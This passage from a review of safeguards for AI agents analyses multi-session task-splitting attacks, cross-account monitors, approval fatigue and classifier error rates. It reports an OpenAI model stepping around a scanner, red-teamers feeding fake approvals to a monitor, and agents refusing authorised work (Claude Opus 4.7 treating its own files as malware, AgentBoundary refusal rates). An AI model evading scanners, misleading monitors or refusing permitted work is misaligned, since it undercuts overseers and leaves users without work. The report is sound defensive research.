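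On the split questions alone, the AUC was 0.985. On the collection of facts, it was 0.159, far below chance. The harmless conversations there were about famous people such as Marie Curie and contained more names and places than the harmful ones, so the accumulation signal rated them as riskier. An operator doesn't know a conversation's type and has to use one threshold for all of them, so the overall AUC is more relevant.

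Even the good result on split questions may come from the way the researchers generated the conversations. Drift alone reached 0.992 on those conversations. When the researchers compared real chats with human-written attacks of the same length, the combined score had an AUC of 0.083, because ordinary users changed the subject more than the attackers did. The compliance signal is also doubtful. It is based on keywords that mark refusals, and on 200 test turns the keyword labels matched Llama Guard 3's only 11.5% of the time, no better than chance.

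Mishra and colleagues therefore recommend the simple score only for showing which signal is rising, and use a small neural network, CRA-Net, as the detector. At each turn, CRA-Net receives the three signals and five other measurements, such as the length of the reply. The table gives its AUC on the original conversations and on new ones built from reworded templates. A second version has extra training that discourages it from relying on features specific to one type of attack.

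| Detector | All types, original | All types, reworded | Split questions, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple score | 0.598 | 0.569 | 0.971 |
| CRA-Net | 0.993 | 0.829 | 0.417 |
| CRA-Net with extra training | 0.919 | 0.919 | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the conversation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

CRA-Net had partly learned the wording of the templates. It also did not generalise to split questions: when it was trained on four other types of attack but no split questions, its AUC on split questions was 0.339. GPT-4o-mini, a small general model from 2024, separated the conversations perfectly from their text alone.

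CRA-Net did better on 750 human-written attacks and 222 ordinary chats, all with three user messages. The version with extra training had an AUC of 0.929, compared with 0.695 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.997 for Qwen3Guard. The attacks and the chats came from different collections, so a detector could have picked up differences unrelated to harm. The threshold set on synthetic data also transferred poorly. With it, the basic CRA-Net flagged 1.8% of the ordinary chats but only 20.7% of the attacks.

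The main argument for CRA-Net is that it is small enough to score every turn as it happens. The network needs about 0.2 milliseconds for an eight-turn conversation, but computing its three signals took 73 milliseconds per turn. Llama Guard 3 processed an entire eight-turn conversation in 84 milliseconds, so CRA-Net saves less time than its small size would lead one to expect. The tests covered only chat. Mishra and colleagues suggest how the signals could be adapted to an agent's tool calls, for example by tracking which files it reads and how much access it gains, but they present this as an idea to test.

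### Long-running agents at OpenAI

An agent can also put together a harmful sequence of steps even when the user intends no harm. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's existing evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. Before restoring limited access, the company built new evaluations from these failures, improved the model's training for long tasks, added monitoring of whole trajectories, and gave users more visibility and control.

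In one incident, the model took a series of steps to get around a scanner. OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the result. The company now wants its safeguards to consider what outcome the sequence is leading to, as well as whether each action is allowed. The action monitor does something similar when it rates the current action in light of everything before it.

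The model told the user, and wrote in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. A monitor that read that text would have had direct evidence of the aim. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code, which does not receive the agent's messages, would have had to infer that aim from the tool calls.

Rereading a long run also takes a lot of compute. The split tasks in the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues average about 30 messages, or 42 with the harmless requests inserted. In a run of 1,000 equally long messages, a monitor that rereads the whole history at each new message would read 500,500 messages' worth of text. To read less, it would have to give ratings less often or keep a running summary, as *DreamGuard* does. A summary may leave out an early step that looks important only once the agent reaches a much later one.

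## Detecting a split task across sessions, accounts and agents

Suppose an employee with a harmful goal spreads plan B over a week. On Monday, an agent exports the customer table to a file. On Wednesday, an agent in a new session converts the file to a spreadsheet, and on Friday an agent in a third session emails it outside the company. A monitor that reads only Friday's session has as little information as an agent in DecompBench, because that session contains only a request to send one spreadsheet.

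Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, measured how much separate sessions help such a user. They gave nine models the parts of two harmful tasks: making a phishing kit and making an incendiary device. They counted an attempt as successful if the combined results met at least half the items on a checklist. On average, 18.7% of attempts succeeded when all the parts came in one message, 26% when they came one by one in a single conversation, and 37.4% when each part had its own session. For two of the models, splitting the task made no meaningful difference.

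### What can connect the parts

A monitor can still use several kinds of evidence to find sessions that belong together:

- **The account.** All three sessions in the example belong to one employee. Isak and Dressman suggest payment details, device fingerprints, login tokens and IP addresses as further identifiers.
- **Timing.** Sessions that start seconds apart may come from one program, as they did in the GTG-1002 campaign.
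- **Shared files and systems.** An agent's history usually resets between sessions, but files, database rows and job queues persist, as Azarafrooz (2026) points out in *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*.
- **A common target.** Requests about the same server or company may be related even if they come from different accounts.
- **Outputs that become inputs.** Wednesday's session reads the file that Monday's session wrote, and Friday's email attaches Wednesday's spreadsheet.

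One task's use of another's results is the most specific evidence that the two are linked, because unrelated tasks seldom share results. But many tools store a value without recording which request produced it, so the link is lost. Data labels would preserve it if they stayed attached to the file between sessions.

This evidence shows only which sessions a monitor should judge together, not whether they are harmful. An honest employee who prepares a customer mailing over a week leaves the same links between sessions.

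### Keeping a user's most suspicious requests

A monitor cannot reread a user's whole history at every request, so it needs a rule for what to keep. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, propose a small store, or buffer, for each user:

1. A guard model scores every request on its own.
2. The buffer keeps the 30 highest-scoring requests from the user's history, across all sessions.
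3. At each new request, a model reads the buffer and classifies the user as harmful or harmless.
4. If the verdict is "harmful", the provider denies the user's further requests.

Keeping the 30 most recent requests would be simpler but works poorly for active users. If four of a user's 400 requests belong to a harmful task and are spread evenly, the last 30 contain 0.3 of them on average. The buffer keeps all four if the guard ranks each one among the user's top 30.

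To test this, the researchers needed questions that well-guarded models refuse and weak models cannot answer. They had GPT-4.1 write 4,800 candidates and kept 50, all in biology. A small model split these questions into harmless-looking parts, which served as the harmful requests. The harmless requests were parts of questions from WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge whose questions the guarded models almost always answer. The "harmless" users therefore also ask about dangerous biology, which makes them harder to tell apart from the harmful ones than ordinary users would be.

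Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 on single requests and 0.76 after training on examples of the same attack. Judging users by their buffered requests raised this only to 0.79. The larger Llama 3 70B gained more from the buffers, from 0.71 to 0.86, probably because it was better at reasoning about 30 requests together.

When one request in 100 was harmful and the threshold was low enough to reach 90% recall, only 13.0% of the buffer's flags were correct, so a provider that blocked users on this evidence would block mostly innocent people. Only 1.5% of flags were correct when requests were judged separately, but that figure appears to be a share of flagged requests, while the buffer's is a share of flagged users, so the improvement is hard to interpret. The paper also lists a "false positive rate" of 87.0% for the buffer. This seems to be the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of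 harmless users who were flagged, because in every row it equals one minus the share of correct flags.

### Keeping an inventory of what the agent produced

Isak and Dressman object to ranking requests by suspicion because a part of a split task may not look suspicious until the other parts exist. Their detector, Magnet, instead records what the agent has produced for each user. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After session j, a model reads the agent's output and marks which components it contains, giving a list of zeros and ones, v_j. The user's inventory is

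V = v_1 OR v_2 OR … OR v_n,

so a component is present if any session produced it. Magnet flags the user when the inventory covers a set fraction of any attack's list. If an attack needs five components and the threshold is 60%, the third component triggers the flag, even if it arrives months after the first.

The test had 336 cases, half of them attacks. The harmless half mixed ordinary chats with failed attack attempts. The counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

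| What the detector judges | Attacks detected, of 168 | Harmless cases flagged, of 168 |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 75 (44.6%) | 3 |
| The 20 most suspicious messages from all sessions | 121 (72.0%) | 7 |
| Magnet's inventory | 126 (75.0%) | 6 |

Reading across sessions made a large difference, but the two methods of doing so performed similarly overall, with Magnet detecting only five more attacks than the other detector. Magnet's advantage was clearer when repeated messages filled the other detector's 20 places. In the most repetitive histories, Magnet's recall was 66%, compared with 43% for the other detector.

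Magnet can detect only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components, and the test covered just two. The inventory also never shrinks, so a web developer who builds login pages and email tools for several years will legitimately accumulate many of the components of a phishing kit. The test included no such long-term users.

Azarafrooz's results also suggest that a small, selective memory works better than a full log. A detector that read the full log of all sessions in order lost about half its recall on attacks that were visible only across sessions, even though the log fitted easily into the model's context. A detector that kept 50 selected fragments did not show this drop. The evidence is preliminary, because each of the two test sets had only 54 scenarios and all the detectors used Claude models.

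A much smaller experiment, posted on an online forum, passed a short note from each step of a task to the next. The note gave the user's stated intent, the likely real intent and a risk score from 0 to 2, and a score of 2 led to a refusal. The experiment used ten harmful and ten harmless chains of three steps each. The author reports that the note improved GPT-4o's refusals of harmful chains by 10%, which would be one chain, and that GPT-5.2 refused earlier in 20%. The note caused no refusals of harmless chains. These results justify little more than a larger test. If the note wrongly stopped 26% of harmless chains, a sample of ten would still contain no such case about 5% of the time. The harmful chains also came from prompts written as complete attack requests, so their steps may have looked more suspicious than those of a real split task.

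### Finding related requests from different accounts

Both the buffer and Magnet need to know which sessions belong to one user. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, instead group requests by meaning, whichever account they come from:

1. An ordinary monitor scores each request from 0 to 1.
2. The system converts the request and its context into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and adds it to the closest cluster of earlier requests. If no cluster is close enough, it starts a new one.
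3. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious entries.
4. A second model reads those entries together with the new request in two cases: when the request is suspicious but not enough to refuse, or when suspicion has built up across the cluster.

Comparing a new request with clusters of earlier requests takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier request. If a million requests form 2,000 clusters, each new request needs 2,000 comparisons instead of a million. The second model runs so rarely that about 99% of requests have almost no added delay.

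The attacks were security puzzles that stood in for real intrusions. One model divided each puzzle among helper agents, and the researchers mixed the resulting conversations into harmless traffic, mostly from coding agents. An attack counted as detected if the monitor denied any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations refused |
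|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clusters across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clusters across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

In the last row, the monitor refuses about three harmless conversations for every two harmful ones in the traffic. Harmful conversations are presumably a far smaller share of traffic on real services, and the researchers report that the advantage of clustering narrows as harmless traffic grows very large.

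Six people then spent two months attacking the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked, and the weaknesses they found led to changes in its design. They tended to reuse variants of the same attack across accounts, so clustering helped to detect ordinary jailbreaks too. A monitor that reads text from many users is also exposed to instructions hidden in that text. Some of the attackers tried to mislead the second model with text that imitated approvals, and the monitor caught 528 of the 644 sessions in which they did this.

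### When nothing links the accounts

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a monitor can't distinguish a split task from unrelated honest requests if the provider's records are identical in both cases. Suppose three accounts each request a different part of a task. One person may control all three and combine the answers, or three strangers may each need one part for honest work. Every monitor that relies on identical records must respond the same way to both. A better model or a longer memory doesn't help, because the records don't show who receives the answers.

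They also calculate what protection costs in this situation. Their 91 harmful tasks require 365 functions in total, such as a piece of code that converts a file. Assume that for each function there is one request from the attacker and one from an honest user, with nothing to tell them apart. Blocking one function is enough to stop a task, but on average each blocked attack request comes with one blocked honest request. If the provider blocks B honest requests on average, the lowest possible attack success rate is

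1 − B / 91.

Stopping every attack therefore means blocking 91 of the 365 honest requests, or 25%. A provider that blocks at most 1% of honest requests can stop only about 4% of the attacks.

If honest users keep the same accounts and the attack comes from new ones, the provider can treat a new account as a warning sign and block few established users. This advantage disappears when attackers can try again after a refusal. The researchers tested ten monitoring policies with caps of 1% on blocked requests for the same functions and 0.5% on blocked unrelated requests. Each policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded a cap.

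This is a worst case in which attackers leave no usable links. The six people who attacked the clustering monitor left some, and so did GTG-1002. Providers can also add evidence from outside the requests. Sun, Zhao and colleagues suggest reliable identity checks, a cost for opening new accounts, permissions limited to a stated purpose, and control over how outputs are used.

If a user divides a task among several companies' models, no company has the full record, and the companies could assemble it only by sharing their users' histories. The organisation under attack may then be the only party with evidence of every step. A model that runs on the user's own computer sends no requests to any provider. A provider may still receive the difficult parts of the task if that model is too weak to do them, but this protection shrinks as open models improve.

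### When one agent delegates to another

Agents also split tasks among themselves, which can hide who requested each step. Suppose the office agent decides on its own to send the customer file to the partner and delegates the email to a helper agent. In the helper's session, the office agent's instruction appears where the user's message normally would. A classifier that reads only this session would assume the user had requested the email.

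Anthropic runs its Claude Code classifier both before and after the main agent delegates a task to a helper agent. Before the helper starts, the classifier compares the task with what the user said and can block the delegation. The helper's own actions go through the usual checks as it works. When it finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did, because a planted instruction may have taken it off course. If this review finds a problem, the main agent still receives the results, preceded by a security warning.

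The final review mainly protects what the main agent does next, because the helper may already have sent the email. Anthropic has not published separate error rates for the checks at the start and end of the handoff.

These checks work because Claude Code manages both agents and has the original user's messages. In the GTG-1002 campaign, the attackers' own software delegated the work, so Anthropic had no handoff to inspect and had to connect the sessions afterwards.

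### A comparison with cash reporting

US banks have dealt with split transactions for decades. Under the regulations that implement the Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. If it knows that several cash deposits in one business day are by or for the same person, it must add them together, and it must do the same for withdrawals. Three deposits of $4,000 at three branches therefore count as $12,000. Dividing transactions to avoid the report is a separate offence, called structuring, even if the money is legal.

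The rule is workable because a bank can add up a customer's deposits and compare the total with the limit without guessing what the customer intends to do with the money. Banks must also verify who their customers are. A false alarm does little harm, because the bank files a report and the deposit still goes through.

Requests to an agent have no such unit to add up. Two actions can be enough to cause a leak, even though fifty questions about spreadsheets do not. Magnet's count of components comes closest to a running total, but experts have to write a new list of components for every kind of harm. Many AI accounts also require much less proof of identity than bank accounts do. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest that providers could strengthen identity or payment checks, and point to banks' identification rules as a possible basis.

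The offence of structuring would be even harder to copy, because it depends on proving that someone divided the money to avoid a report. People routinely divide work among sessions and agents because it works well, so the division itself is weak evidence of their purpose.

### Privacy

To detect a few harmful users, a provider would have to keep and join everyone's histories. Joined histories are useful to a monitor because they reveal more than separate ones. For example, a user's questions about a medicine, an employment contract and flats in another city may together show that the user is ill and about to leave both a job and a partner, even though each question is unremarkable by itself.

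Some providers may already have taken this objection into account. *The Violation State* (2026) describes 30 ChatGPT sessions that repeatedly triggered copyright refusals. Each new session started with the same safety behaviour, and the account received no warnings or added scrutiny. The paper interprets this as a choice that favours privacy, but acknowledges that account-level checks might work over longer periods than the experiment covered. Thirty sessions of copyright refusals are also weak evidence of how OpenAI handles suspected attacks.

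One reply is to delete histories quickly, which limits what a leak or a curious employee could expose but also limits detection. With 30 days of history, a monitor could connect the three sessions in the office example but not parts requested in January and March. Deletion would also help the web developer, whose old components would drop out of the inventory.

A provider could also keep summaries instead of text. Magnet needs only one yes-or-no entry per component once a model has read the session. But nobody can check an entry such as "has a password form" after the text is gone, so neither a user who disputes a flag nor the reviewer would have evidence to point to. Keeping the relevant passages for flagged components would solve this, but the provider would then be storing some of the most sensitive text.

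The remaining reply is that human reviewers should read a history only when its score passes a threshold. The clustering monitor could work this way, since even its second model reads only a small fraction of the traffic. Software would still score and compare everyone's requests, and some users will object to that alone. Also, if 87% of the flags are wrong, as in the buffer test, most of the people whose histories a reviewer opens will have done nothing harmful.

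## The cost of escalating too often

Reviewing a flagged history takes time even when nothing is wrong. Each question an agent asks before acting also takes time to read, delays the agent until someone answers, and may reduce the attention the next question gets. A system over-escalates when it holds or blocks so many harmless steps or plans that the lost time and attention outweigh the protection gained.

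### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, L the loss if it runs, c the cost of a review, and r the reviewer's catch rate, meaning the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops. On average, a review prevents a loss of p × r × L. It pays when this exceeds c, so when

p > c / (r × L).

Suppose a review takes two minutes and a harmful action destroys 1,000 minutes of work, a little over two working days. If the reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions, a review saves time on average only when the probability of harm is above 2 / (0.9 × 1,000), or about 0.0022. If the reviewer catches 13.6%, the rate Anthropic measured among paid testers, the threshold rises to about 0.0147. Inattentive reviewers should therefore be given fewer actions to review, because each review prevents less harm.

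If the same loss applied to every step of the office plan, the careful reviewer should check the four steps with a rating above zero. The inattentive reviewer should check only the deletion (0.03) and the email (0.05). For the other two, rated 0.01 each, the downside of asking that reviewer would outweigh the benefit.

Even a poor review is worthwhile if the potential loss is large enough. For a loss of 100,000 minutes, the threshold for the inattentive reviewer falls to about 0.00015. The cutoff that Opoku and Banahene choose for whole runs also accounts for the burden of interruptions, but not for how well the interrupted person decides.

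### How false alarms add up over a task

Anthropic's full classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, and its fast filter alone blocks 8.5%. If the errors are independent, the full classifier has about a 33% chance (1 − 0.996^100) of raising at least one false alarm in a task of 100 checked actions.

| Checked actions in the task | At least one false alarm at 0.4% | At least one false alarm at 8.5% |
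|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 59% |
| 100 | 33% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 98% | almost certain |

Errors in a real project are probably not independent. A classifier that misjudges a team's usual deployment command is likely to misjudge it again the next day. The average is still 0.4 false alarms per 100 actions, but if the alarms come in groups of four, only about 10% of tasks have any. A few teams would then get most of the interruptions.

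### Why most flags are wrong when harm is rare

If one in 10,000 plans is harmful, a million plans include 100 harmful ones. A monitor with 94% recall and a 10% false positive rate, like the action monitor on split tasks, would flag 94 of them, along with 99,990 harmless plans. Only about one in 1,065 of its flags would be correct.

A flagged plan is about nine times as likely to be harmful as an average one, but its probability of being harmful is still only 0.00094, below the 0.0022 threshold for the careful reviewer. With a two-minute review, checking every flag is worthwhile only if the damage from a harmful plan is equivalent to losing more than about 2,400 minutes. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false positive rate would have to fall below 0.01%.

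The rate of one in 10,000 is an assumption. The true rate depends on who uses the agent and for what, and it can't be estimated from a benchmark in which half the cases are harmful. Flagging conversations in which the agent has already refused would add more reviews.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many actions pay less attention to each one, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic measured this in a study published in August 2026, with 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. In each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it.

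The testers stopped the command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked the same commands 937 times (89%). The published counts give this breakdown:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

A second check by these testers would have added little protection, because they stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They might have been more careful if they had been prompted only about those commands.

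The testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. With the values used above, this decline would raise the threshold for asking them from 0.012 to 0.04, so asking about the office agent's deletion would no longer be worthwhile. Each unnecessary question therefore also makes the necessary ones less useful. Fatigue explains the decline, but not why testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session.

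The study's participants had less reason to be careful than most users, because the code and the machine were not theirs and they could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment mattered. Anthropic also sells the product that won the comparison. A reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%, and the study doesn't report a false alarm rate for either side.

Data from real sessions suggest the same thing, but less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the rate of harm in all sessions. Users also choose their mode, and those who approve commands by hand may work on riskier systems.

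#### How users avoid the questions

Many users turn off some or all of the prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, in 31 the prompt was uninformative, and some had both problems. For example, an agent may ask for permission to run a setup script without explaining what the script does, so even a user who reads the prompt carefully can't tell whether to approve it.

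### Independent studies of approval

In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people caught far more. The study had 113 participants without software backgrounds, who supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the agent's 18 actions, seven went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. Participants worked under one of three designs:

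| Who decides when to ask | Questions per person | Overreach blocked | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: every action needs approval | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| A model, action by action | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| The participant, through four standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

The model in the second design asked about all seven overreaching actions. Participants answered eight fewer questions than when they had to approve everything, but they were no stricter about those seven actions, approving 46.1% of them compared with 40.3%. Eighteen questions in a few minutes may be too few to tire anyone.

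The standing rules performed worst because participants rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved 66.8% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Participants had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran under this design.

Yan described every action in plain language, which may explain much of the difference from Anthropic's 13.6%. Dangerous actions were also frequent, at seven in 18, and some were not obviously unwelcome. Participants approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight in 98 of 109 cases, and many may have wanted it. Yan was the study's only author, used a scripted agent, and recruited extra participants for the standing rules after the initial random assignment. After correction for multiple comparisons, the rules were reliably worse than approving everything but not reliably worse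 than the model's filter.

#### Better questions take longer to answer

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested what a prompt should contain. One scenario is almost the same as plan B. A user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals, but a planted instruction leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into the report. The agent then asks for permission to email the report to the approved address.

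Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The arguments, the user's original limits and a log of all earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
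| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. Stating the consequence, for example that the attachment contains raw invoice rows, may have helped further, but this is uncertain. The adjusted result was 7.9 percentage points better than with the plain log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Half the requests were dangerous, so the volunteers also had more reason to stay alert than people at work do.

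The longest prompts took about twice as long as the short description, and reviewers turned down more harmless requests with them. Both costs can go into the threshold. If a reviewer wrongly denies a share f of harmless actions and each wrong denial costs d, a review pays when

p × r × L > c + (1 − p) × f × d.

Suppose a short prompt takes two minutes, a prompt that states the consequence takes four, a wrong denial wastes 20, and the loss is again 1,000. With the catch rates and wrong denials that Hossain and colleagues measured, neither prompt is worth using when the probability of harm is below about 0.008. Above about 0.010, the longer prompt is better. The office agent should therefore use the longer prompt for the email and shouldn't ask before it lists a folder.

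### Reviewing plans instead of single actions

Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely. This is plausible because a plan usually comes once per task, describes the work in ordinary language, and includes choices that the user cares about.

The figures don't show that people notice dangerous plans, because a user may reject a plan for using the wrong software library or changing more than necessary. A 3% rejection rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness either. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would reject only 0.01% of actions. To find out how well people review plans, researchers would have to plant a dangerous step in a plan, as Anthropic did with single commands.

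Reviewing the whole plan at once reduces the number of questions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey, lists plan review among the ways to reduce fatigue and names two systems that use it, ACE and Devin. The office plan has a 0.097 probability of harm if the steps fail independently. With a loss of 1,000 minutes, a ten-minute review saves time on average if the reviewer would catch more than about 10% of harmful plans. But the approval covers only the plan as written, so a new destination or a failed step would require a new question.

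The survey also describes drawbacks of the other remedies. A rule that always allows a command reduces the number of questions but lets more actions run unchecked, and automatic approval inside a sandbox is only as safe as the sandbox's settings.

### A filter in two stages

Anthropic's classifier applies its reasoning stage only to actions that its fast filter has flagged. This cuts false positives from 8.5% to 0.4% but raises misses on 52 real cases of overstepping from 6.6% to 17%. Both stages read the same input and differ only in their final instruction.

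The second stage can clear a flag but can't add one, so misses can only increase. The rates imply that it clears about 95% of false alarms and about 11% of correct flags. Anthropic also found that misses rose from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

Whether the second stage is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed harm is than a false alarm. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, the second stage prevents about 810 false alarms and adds 0.104 missed harms on average over 10,000 actions. It is therefore worthwhile unless a missed harm is more than about 7,800 times as bad as a false alarm. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, that threshold falls to about 780 times.

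These ratios are rough because the sample has only 52 cases. Nine misses in 52 are consistent with a true miss rate from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic recommends auto mode to people who would otherwise skip permission checks, and concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

### Returning a denial to the agent

A false alarm is less disruptive if the agent can recover without a person's help. When auto mode blocks an action, it returns the refusal and the reason to the agent as the result of the tool call, along with an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block. A wrong denial then usually means one extra attempt.

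A false alarm can waste a whole night of an agent's work. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three proposed code changes in the morning. If a false alarm had stopped it at 10:05, the agent would have waited until he came back.

After three denials in a row, or 20 in a session, Anthropic's system hands the decision to the user, or ends the run if no user is present. Independent false alarms would almost never trigger either limit. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session would need 5,000 checked actions on average to collect 20. Three denials in a row more likely mean that the classifier has misunderstood the task or that the agent keeps trying to do something it shouldn't.

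However, letting an agent continue after a denial gives an agent with a harmful aim more than one attempt. If the classifier had an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt, the chance that at least one of three got through would be about 43%. Real attempts at the same goal are similar, so the true figure is probably lower, but still higher than if the agent had to stop at the first denial. Trębacz and colleagues watch for attempts to game the reviewer and end the run after repeated denials.

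### Error rates of Auto-review

OpenAI's Auto-review also returns denials, and in the company's internal use, Codex found an acceptable way to continue after more than half of them. Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions stopped for a person about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. In their snapshot of 10,000 actions, 720 requests would have gone to the user under manual approval, but only three did under Auto-review.

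The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests to act outside the sandbox that users had approved. It denied the other 0.9%, but some of those denials may have been correct if users approve almost everything.

The safety tests gave these results:

| Test | Harmful cases denied |
|---|---|
| Synthetic cases of overstepping | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection: running remote code, stealing secrets, uploading data | 99.3% |
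| Prompt injection, including destructive deletions and data tampering | 90.2% |
| The hard part of MonitoringBench, counting a denial at any step | 96.1% |

The researchers consider many of the misses in the third row too minor to justify a denial. They also found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands that the user had not authorised, and they warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee.

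The 90.3% can't be compared directly with the 83% of real overstepping that Anthropic's classifier catches, because OpenAI's cases are synthetic and Anthropic's came from actual sessions. The approval rates also differ, because each product sends a different set of actions to its reviewer.

### Tests by outside companies

Anthropic had two outside companies test auto mode and published the results itself. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a repository is public. On attacks that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the share missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic gives no corresponding figure for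 false alarms, so the new version may also have blocked more harmless actions.

Trajectory Labs tested prompt injection with 72 scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode. With permission checks turned off, the success rate against Claude models was still only 0.09%. The models resisted nearly all of these attacks unaided, so the test is much better evidence about the models than about the classifier. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19.03% of attacks succeeded with full access and no reviewer, and 5.83% succeeded under Auto-review. This suggests that Auto-review stopped about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

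OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison. The test also left out the protections in both companies' browser extensions.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the test least favourable to auto mode, which the researchers describe as the first independent evaluation. They wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the reach of the action or its risk was not. The agent's attempts produced 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went too far, partly because 36.8% of all the actions were edits to project files, which skip the classifier. But even among the 160 actions the classifier did judge, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

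Ji and colleagues attribute the gap from Anthropic's figures to the different workload, not to an error by Anthropic. Most everyday requests are not deliberately vague. The test also dates from April 2026, before the changes that followed Apollo's attacks. Still, vague requests are common enough that a company shouldn't expect a 0.4% false positive rate on all its work. Some of the 31.9% may have been reasonable, since a careful person might have asked what the user meant.

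### Agents that refuse harmless work

An agent can also over-escalate without a monitor. In preliminary tests for *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes treated the files in its own workspace as untrusted code that needed a malware check. It then refused to edit them and made no progress. The researchers added a note to every agent's instructions saying that the workspace files were the agent's own.

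Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026) measured this more systematically in *AgentBoundary*. They made related versions of each harmful task, with the same tools and a similar workflow. One version looks risky but is authorised, and another looks routine but requires something forbidden, so an agent that reacts to appearances will fail both.

| Agent | Completed risky-looking authorised tasks | Stayed safe on routine-looking forbidden tasks |
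|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, uncensored version | 90.2% | 66.4% |

An agent can fail an authorised task by refusing it or by making a mistake, so GPT-5.5 did not necessarily refuse the other 71.3%. The two Qwen rows suggest that caution causes more failures than mistakes do, at least for Qwen. The uncensored version completed 90.2% of the same tasks, so most of them were within the model's ability.

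Kimi K3 completed twice as many authorised tasks as GPT-5.5 and was equally safe, so safety does not necessarily require refusing harmless work. Yang and colleagues also trained a small model to correct the agent's reasoning just before it acts. Across ten configurations, this raised completion of the authorised tasks by an average of 18.2 percentage points and safety on the forbidden ones by 5.4 points. A guard that only blocked tool calls lowered completion for three of the four models tested, including GPT-5.5, which fell from 28.7% to 18.2%.

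These tasks are meant to look alarming, and a language model simulated the tools, so the completion rates don't show how often agents complete everyday tasks. The corrections also lowered GPT-5.5's safety across all task types from 99.4% to 95.5%.

#### Holding work that evidence has cleared

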